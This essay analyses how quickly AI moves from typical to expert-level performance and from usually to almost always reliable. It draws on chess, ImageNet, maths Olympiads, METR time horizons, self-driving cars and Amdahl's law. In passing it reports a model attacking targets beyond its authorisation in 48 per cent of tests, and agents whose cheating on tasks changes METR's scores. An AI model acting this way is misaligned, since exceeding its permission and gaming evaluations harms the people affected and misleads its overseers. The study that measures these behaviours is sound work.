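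*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers the 38 years from a program shown on television in 1956 to the program Chinook's match against the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Chinook drew six games with Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, and it never beat him. AI Impacts calls its data somewhat unreliable. AI progressed faster in the computer game StarCraft, taking about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

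The picture test is the exception. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and allows five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained human level on five people, the researchers and their friends, who got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81 per cent. The trained level, 94.9 per cent, is the score of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. The best program passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015.

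Five friends are a poor sample, and the trained level is far below what people could reach. Chess players study for decades, but nobody practises ImageNet for that long. If some people did, the human range would be wider and AI would have taken longer to cross it. Part of the difference between 3 years and 49 therefore comes from how hard people have practised.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile them

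Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and Grace's data convinced him too. He tried several ways of fitting them together.

One is that brains did not evolve for chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, but it does only a couple of sums a second. People may play chess in the same roundabout way, with the best players using much more of the brain's real power. The worst players would then be close to the worst possible, however impressive their brains are at other things.

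The table fits Yudkowsky's idea rather well. Chess programs spent no measurable time below the human range, because a person who has just learned the rules is already near the bottom. In object recognition, which animals can also do, programs spent more than 14 years below the range and only three inside it. But this compares one task with three, and the human at the top of the range for object recognition had very little training. Alexander himself thought driving was a counterexample, since it uses natural abilities and yet self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst drivers and the best. He wrote that before today's driverless taxi services.

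He also considered that a program might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and land in the human range only on average. Current AI is jagged in this way. He was puzzled that the average fell inside the human range so often. The likely reason, given by a commenter on a related puzzle, is that people arrange contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

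His last suggestion was that Yudkowsky's scale is wrong. Suppose mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that starts at zero and gains four points a year reaches the chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot after twelve and a half, then needs another 37 and a half years to reach Einstein. Alexander found some support in brain sizes. In one sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference is about as large as the one between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He rightly treats this as a very rough guide, because brain size predicts intelligence only weakly.

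AI could still cross a wide range quickly. Alexander reasoned that if evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted that this didn't match the AI of the time, when every improvement to a chess program took a lot of work. It matches language models much better, because developers have improved them in large part by adding computing power and training.

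Much of the dispute goes away once width and speed are separate:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ speed of improvement.

Yudkowsky's claim was about the width, measured in brain design, whereas Grace's dates measure the whole fraction. Her 2015 essay shows how much the speed could matter. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubled, so crossing the 2,082 points from beginner to world record on hardware alone would take between 35 and 69 doublings. Grace then made a very rough estimate for brains. Doubling a brain's size increases it by about seven standard deviations, and size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so intelligence would rise by about two standard deviations. If half of that carries over to chess, where a standard deviation is about 300 points, each doubling adds 300 points and seven doublings would be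 enough. Grace called the correlations "problematic", and they don't show what happens seven standard deviations out. Still, the same human range could take five or ten times as many doublings with one method as with another.

### Why percentiles mislead about distance

On a bell curve, an AI that has reached the 90th percentile has covered much less than nine tenths of the distance to the top. The step from the 50th percentile to the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations, and the step from the 90th to the 99.99th, the best person in 10,000, is another 2.44.

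Suppose a system took three years to go from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and continues to gain the same number of standard deviations each year:

| Step | Standard deviations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th to 90th percentile | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| 90th to 99th | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 99th to 99.99th | 1.39 | 1.6 |
| 99.99th to the best of 8 billion people | 2.61 | 3.1 |

The table partly supports both sides. After reaching the 90th percentile, the system needs only another 1.2 years to match "nearly everyone", if that means 99 per cent of people. That is less time than it took to go from the 50th percentile to the 90th. Matching the best person alive takes nearly six years from the 90th percentile, about twice as long as the whole climb from the 10th to the 90th. Anyone who watched only the percentile would see a gain of 80 points in the first three years and fewer than ten in the next six. The same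 effect distorts GPT-4's rise on the bar exam.

The gap at the top can be much larger for output. Some kinds of output are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce many times as much as the rest. If the share of people who produce more than x is 1/x², for example, the median person produces 1.4 units, the person at the 90th percentile 3.2, and the person at the 99.99th percentile 100. A system that doubles its output every year would get from the median to the 90th percentile in 1.2 years, but would need another five years to reach the 99.99th.

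Which of these curves applies depends on the ability and can't be determined from percentiles, which only rank people. Intelligence tests don't help much either, because their designers convert the marks to form a bell curve. A standard deviation of IQ therefore reflects how rare a result is, not how much more a person can do. Elo ratings, error rates and hours of work are better for forecasts because they measure performance, not just rank.

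### Trained and untrained people

The curves above also assume one continuous population. For most skilled work, people fall into two groups, a small one that has trained for years and a large one that has not trained at all. Imagine 999 people who have never studied dentistry and score between 0 and 20 on a dental exam, and one dentist who scores 85. A system that scores 21 is ahead of 99.9 per cent of them but still 64 points behind the dentist. Even if it passed the last hundred untrained people in a week, we could not infer from that how long the remaining 64 points will take.

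Typical people are often just people without training. A thousand years ago a typical person couldn't read, and schools have changed that without changing the brain much. So the difference between a typical person and an expert comes largely from years of study.

A language model learns from what experts have written along with everything else, so it can pick up much of their knowledge without first reaching the level of the average person. This helps most in fields like mathematics, where experts write down what they know and somebody can check the answers. It helps less with skills that people learn mainly by doing, because less is written about them.

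### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI crossing this range quickly. According to Amodei, AI still struggled with elementary school arithmetic around the beginning of 2023. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, sets six problems that require full proofs. In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold, but that five young people got full marks.

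In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored a perfect 42 on the maths Olympiad problems. It was the lightest model in its family, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and RedNote said that it allowed no human help and sent its answers to the organisers for marking. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other leading models and reported a score of 42 for each.

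The contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so even the weakest of them is far from typical. A perfect score puts AI level with the top 1 per cent of contestants. It can't show whether AI is better than they are, because 42 is the maximum. The scores of 28, 35 and 42 look like a steady gain of one problem a year, but the Olympiad can't show any further gain, however much AI improves.

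Research problems have no such ceiling. In June 2026 a project called First Proof released the results of a test on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reports that none of the four systems entered met the standard of a top mathematician. The four were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups. Two of the strongest candidates, Google's Aletheia and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, did not take part.

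Five months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs. Because the proof was joint work, it doesn't show how Claude alone would rank among mathematicians. But AI went from struggling with school arithmetic to contributing to that proof in under four years, while comparable progress in chess took 49. If the human range in mathematics is wide, as the Putnam scores suggest, then AI has moved through it far faster than it did in chess.

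### Telling AI-made portraits from photographs

*Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows AI passing a human average. The study used real photographs and versions of the same faces that two AI image generators had made in July 2025. The 1,667 adults each judged whether 20 pictures were real, and the 19 models each judged 198.

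| | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (tested July 2026) | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 88.6% |
| People in their twenties | 88.5% |
| People in their thirties | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 87.1% |
| All adults | 85.2% |
| People in their forties | 80.5% |
| People in their fifties | 71.8% |
| People in their sixties | 65.9% |

In June, the best of 14 models scored about the same as people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, two of five new models scored higher than the average person in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 only tied with that group in the main test, but it averaged 91.9 per cent when the researchers repeated the test five times with different practice pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1 per cent.

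"Overtaken young adults" here means overtaken their average. Scores in that age group had a standard deviation of 10 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol was only

(92.8 − 88.5) ÷ 10 = 0.43

standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve is about the 67th percentile. Some of the spread in human scores is luck, because 20 pictures make a short test. Removing an estimate of that luck raises the model to about the 73rd percentile. Either way, roughly a quarter to a third of people in their twenties would still be ahead of it. The study compared the models with averages and didn't look for the best individuals, so the four weeks are the time from a tie with average young adults to a modest lead over them.

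Claude Fable 5's result shows that a gap can be easier to close than it looks. The model recognised all 132 AI-made pictures, but it also called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs AI. Psychologists distinguish the ability to tell two things apart, called d′, from a tendency to prefer one answer. Fable 5's d′ was 3.41, compared with 2.33 for the average person in their twenties. A viewer with no preference for either answer gets a share Φ(d′/2) right, where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. With Fable 5's d′, that share is about 96 per cent. Most of the model's mistakes came from its tendency to answer "AI", and a different threshold might be enough to avoid them.

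The scores are open to some doubt. The pictures had been online since August 2025, in files that revealed which were real, so a model could have been trained on the answers. Also, all the fakes came from two generators that are well over a year old.

### When "soon" follows

Extrapolating to the level of the best people has worked before. AI Impacts reproduces a chart of chess ratings that someone apparently drew before 1993, and its projection of future ratings turned out to be about right. The forecaster had decades of ratings on a scale that went well past the best human, and could estimate the time left by dividing the remaining rating gap by the recent rate of improvement.

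Where AI has a record like that, "soon" can be a sound conclusion, and a high percentile adds little support for it. If a system gains 200 Elo points a year and is 300 behind the best player, it will probably catch up in a year or two. The case is stronger if the system has already passed some trained experts, as AI had in mathematics before it reached full marks at the Olympiad. It is much weaker when the only people in the comparison are untrained, when the test has run out of hard questions, or when the evidence is a jump between two model releases. The portrait study can support a forecast that AI will beat most adults at that task, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the best adults are.

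Fast progress from typical to best in single skills isn't enough to support a forecast about nearly everything. Grace argued in 2015 that if many narrow skills cross the human range at different times, general ability won't cross it much faster than they do. It can easily take longer. Suppose AI takes five years to go from typical to best at each of ten skills, and starts on a new one each year. It will master the first in year 5 and the last in year 14. If each skill took half as long, AI would still not master the last until year 11.5, because most of the wait comes from the late starts. AI will match the best people at all ten skills soon only if it has already started on all of them, or if one improvement brings the late ones forward together.

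## From usually right to almost always right

A system that can do what the best people do may still fail to do it every time. In a job with many steps, a success rate that sounds high can be far too low. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of getting through twenty steps is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, its probability of finishing a 20-step job without error is 0.82. To finish the job 95 per cent of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 390, instead of one in 20.

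The same arithmetic makes small gains more valuable than they look. Raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99 per cent halves the failure rate, so the system can do a job twice as long with the same chance of finishing. Someone who watched only the success rate per step would think progress had nearly stopped while the length of the jobs the system could finish kept doubling.

All this assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on its own, can often check its work. If it catches and fixes nine of every ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95 per cent to 99.5 per cent, and it finishes all twenty steps 90 per cent of the time. Human programmers, who make mistakes constantly, do much the same when they run a program to see what breaks.

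### Time horizons and half-lives

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR uses to measure how long a job AI can manage. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent's fitted chance of success is 50 per cent. Task length always means human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

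The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of the curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where t is the length of the task and T50 is the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work then has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task it can do with success rate p is

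T50 × log₂(1/p),

which is 0.32 of T50 for 80 per cent and about one seventieth of T50 for 99 per cent. A ten-hour horizon therefore shrinks to 3 hours 13 minutes at 80 per cent and to about nine minutes at 99. Every further nine (99.9 per cent, 99.99 and so on) divides it by about ten again.

METR's measurements show an even bigger drop between 50 and 80 per cent:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
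|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The last row is METR's first estimate, made before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, and the three rows come from two versions of the task set. But the half-life model predicts 0.32 for all three rows, and the newest AI model is the furthest from that value.

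### Is the failure rate constant?

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton fitted a curve with one extra parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If all had the same T50, their success rates would be:

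| Length of task | Half-life model | AI (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, Hamilton's curve cuts the 99 per cent horizon from nine minutes to about half a minute. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 per cent horizon about twenty times as long as Hamilton's, which would be around ten minutes. He concluded that 99 per cent horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

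The risk may not fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same kind of curve appears when tasks simply differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The overall success rate is then 75 per cent on one-hour tasks, 47 per cent on ten-hour tasks and 44 per cent on twenty-hour tasks. It drops steeply and then flattens out because by ten hours nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. Zhao proves that METR's curves are compatible even with a risk that rises during a task.

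There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, whereas independent runs would have done so about 60 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent success rate therefore often reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Anyone who can learn which are which can hand over the first kind with confidence, but retrying a failed task often won't help.

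Zhao's own experiments showed a problem that the compounding formula leaves out. Two AI models worked through tasks whose steps a program could check one by one. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell even on the first steps, which were unchanged. This happened in all four experiments, and longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A success rate measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate accuracy on the same steps in a long task.

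### From test tasks to real work

METR's latest update came out in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It was doubling every seven months when Ord proposed the half-life model. At the faster rate, even a very large gap between the 50 and 99 per cent horizons could amount to a fairly short delay, because the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length less than two years after the 50 per cent horizon did, or about three years after it if k is 0.6.

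The week is a rough figure. Before the update, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. The result also depends on how METR counts cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

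The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

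METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with clear instructions and a program can usually score the result. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), on how its agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

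*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation of METR's. The extrapolation gave an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different index of AI ability, not a METR measurement, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap, which suggests that a forecast about jobs should start from success rates on those jobs.

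### Two years of reliability tests

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, shows how large the gap can be between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with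 moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the general ones.

The detailed results are more mixed. Agents handled tool failures well, but many gave different results when a request was reworded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The newest models' stated confidence was closer to their real success rate, and they broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But on the general tasks, they were no better than earlier models at telling which of their attempts had failed. People who use these agents have the same problem as Bar-Hillel's readers, who couldn't tell which sentence in twenty was wrong.

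"Reliability" has a particular meaning here. To score consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of the attempts at a task that succeed, calculate

(2p − 1)²,

and average the results over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that fails five times out of five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, but so does one success out of five. An agent could therefore go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time with no change in its score. The researchers chose this deliberately, to keep reliability separate from ability, and it is useful for someone who needs to know what an agent will do tomorrow. But slow progress on this score is compatible with a large drop in the number of failures.

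### What another nine costs

Developers can only fix failures they know about. They will notice a failure that happens once in ten attempts on the first afternoon, but one that happens once in 100,000 may not turn up for months. They also fix the common causes first. If a system fails 1 per cent of the time because of a single bug, one repair eliminates the failures. If the same 1 per cent comes from a thousand causes, each producing one failure in 100,000 attempts, fixing ten of them only lowers the failure rate to 0.99 per cent. Engineers call these rare and varied cases the long tail.

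Higher reliability also takes more testing to prove. After n attempts without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Establishing 99 per cent reliability therefore takes about 300 flawless attempts, and establishing 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000.

Computing power may follow a similar pattern. In many experiments, a model's error falls as a power law of the computing power C that developers use to train it:

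error = c × C^(−a),

where c and a are constants. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^(1/a) times as much computing power. That is 100 times as much if a is 0.5, and ten billion times if a is 0.1. The best-known measurement, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, put a at only about 0.05, which would mean 10²⁰ times. But they were measuring how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. That is a different thing from how often it fails at a task, and small improvements in prediction have often come with large jumps in what models can do.

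A power law doesn't have to mean a slowdown in time either. If a is 0.5 and computing power grows fourfold every year, each nine takes

log(100) ÷ log(4) = 3.3 years,

and the next one takes another 3.3. Progress is steady for as long as somebody pays for the growth, and better methods shorten the wait.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team for five years, similarly described the work there as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview. He said that a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines while he was there. By that rule, going from 90 to 99.99 per cent takes about three times as much work as reaching 90 did. Bar-Hillel expected the last part of translation to take far more work than this rule implies.

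### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98.2 per cent of a 2,849-mile drive across the United States, while a researcher worked the pedals. A person had to steer for the other 50 miles or so, and since nobody could be sure where those miles would come, someone had to sit behind the wheel for the whole trip.

The forecasts came later. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Karpathy recalls a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

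Human drivers set a very high standard. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for every death on the road. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. This figure again comes from the 3/n rule. Even 10,000 perfect trips provide very little evidence about how often a car would kill someone.

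A single rare case can also end a company's plans. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

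Waymo has done much better. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. They still made some strange mistakes. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, including some after an update meant to prevent it.

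This history supports the critics on timing, because it took 25 years to get from 98.2 per cent of a trip to the first public service without a driver. It doesn't support the stronger view that the last few per cent stay out of reach. In the cities where Waymo operates, its cars handled enough of the rare situations to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### When the last points go quickly

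On many benchmarks the last few points have taken months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and had near-perfect scores in research mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes 37 tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale on four.

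OpenAI also tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was zero. That is a fall in a failure rate, on exactly the kind of behaviour where reliability matters most, and it took one generation of models. (A score of zero still has a margin. If there were 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.)

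Benchmarks differ from driving mostly in where the remaining failures come from. A benchmark is a fixed list, and the items a model still gets wrong often share a cause, so a single change can fix most of them, as Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Self-driving cars keep encountering situations that nobody has listed, and fixing how they respond to school buses doesn't help when a pedestrian is trapped under the car.

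Some of the last points on a benchmark are also not worth gaining. When other researchers checked the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, they found mistakes in 24, such as wrong official answers. A critic who pointed to the missing part of a score on that test would partly have been pointing to errors in the test itself.

Anyone extrapolating from success on 95 per cent of attempts to success on nearly all of them should first look at the remaining failures. If most have a single cause and somebody is working on it, it is reasonable to expect near-total success soon. If every failure is different, Karpathy's march of nines is the better guide.

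### Blind spots in Go programs

A failure rate is an average over the situations that happen to come up. It is a fair summary as long as nobody can choose those situations, but in games an opponent can.

The Go program KataGo is stronger than any human player. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Yet their program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

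It built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround the group with a large ring, and then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger, but KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

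If positions of this kind come up in a share q of games and KataGo loses 97 per cent of those, they add 0.97 × q to its loss rate. Against ordinary opponents q might be one in 10,000, so KataGo loses about one game in 10,000 this way, which is practically invisible in its average results. An opponent who knows about the weakness can push q close to 1, and KataGo then loses almost every game, even though its skill in ordinary games hasn't changed.

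The fault was hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, which helped against the original attacker. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved version and won 91 per cent of games. They also tried repeatedly training attackers and then training KataGo to resist them. After nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

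This is a strong argument against trusting an average wherever someone gains from a failure, as in fraud detection, computer security or war. It is much weaker for translating a manual, where nobody is choosing the sentences to cause trouble. Swindlers exploit people's blind spots too, but they have to find each person's separately, whereas a blind spot found in one copy of a program is present in every copy.

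### The human error rate

People fail too, though critics sometimes compare a machine that fails 1 per cent of the time with a person who never fails. By Ord's reading of the data, the professionals who did METR's original tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. ErnestScribbler found that counting the professionals' failed attempts raises the AI models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. These people were new to each project, so they probably did worse than they would in their own jobs. Still, if a success rate of 50 per cent ruled out equivalence, it would rule out these professionals too.

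The computer scientist Edward Felten worked out what this means for the value of AI in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. A right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, so a decision made with error rate e is worth on average

R − e × (R − W).

A machine adds nothing until its error rate falls below the human one, because until then the decision is better left to a person. Its value then rises sharply before levelling off. If people are wrong 4 per cent of the time and the machine's error rate halves every year, the machine provides half of the possible benefit one year after it overtakes them, and seven eighths after three. Later improvements add little because few mistakes are left to remove.

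In this model, what a system lacks matters a great deal until its error rate falls to the human level, and not much after that. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it also explains why a system that is right 95 per cent of the time can be almost worthless when people are right 96 per cent of the time. Felten leaves out cheap machines that work alongside people, which can be useful well before they outperform people. A coding assistant that is wrong one time in ten still saves time if a programmer checks what it writes.

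He also treats all mistakes as equally bad. One of his readers objected that a machine's mistakes may be of a different kind from a person's. Take a clerk who gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, at a cost of £10 each, or 20p per decision. A machine makes half as many mistakes, but one in 50 of them wipes out a customer's records and costs £1,000. Its average cost is

0.01 × (0.98 × £10 + 0.02 × £1,000) = 30p.

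The machine is wrong half as often but does one and a half times the damage. A fair comparison therefore has to use total harm, and for Waymo's cars the drop in serious injuries is better evidence than any count of errors.

Many mistakes can also happen at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car first sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests came in together that the answers were late. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

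## From most of a job to the whole job

Waymo's cars do nearly all of their own driving, but during the power cut they still depended on a few remote workers. Any job that a machine mostly does can stall in the same way. How badly it stalls depends on what the remaining part is and how it fits with the rest.

### How much faster a job can go

Suppose a machine takes over a fraction f of the time a job takes and does that part s times as fast as a person. A person still does the rest at the old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

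1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a machine does 95 per cent of a job instantly, the second term disappears and the job goes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as fast. At 99 per cent, it goes 100 times as fast.

| Share of the job's time automated | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine infinitely fast |
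|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Critics are right that the part of a job a machine can't do limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a machine does 95 per cent of a job, the job can get at most 20 times faster, however much the machine improves at its part. But that is still a large gain, enough to turn four weeks' work into one day's. The limit also rises fastest as the machine gets close to doing the whole job. Automating the first half doubles the limit, while going from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies it by five.

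In practice a machine also creates new work, mainly checking. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how much on 220 professional tasks. An experienced professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, so it needed about four and a half minutes. It won 39 per cent of its comparisons with professional work, and the researchers assumed that the professional would redo the rest from scratch. The expected time is then

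4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 per cent of the time, professionals would have been slower than on their own.

If 85 per cent of attempts were good enough, the same calculation would give a factor of 2.3. If all of them were, it would give 404 ÷ 113.5 = 3.6, and after that only quicker checking would help. The calculation is rather harsh on the models. It ignores the time people spend checking each other's work, and when other experts reviewed the attempts GPT-5 had lost with, they most often judged the work usable but not as good. But it also leaves out the damage done by disasters, and the experts put about 3 per cent of those attempts in that category.

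### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law counts only hours, so doing the last part badly costs nothing in it. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed on the space shuttle Challenger and destroyed it, along with its crew. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In his model a product requires n tasks, and its value depends on their qualities multiplied together:

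output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

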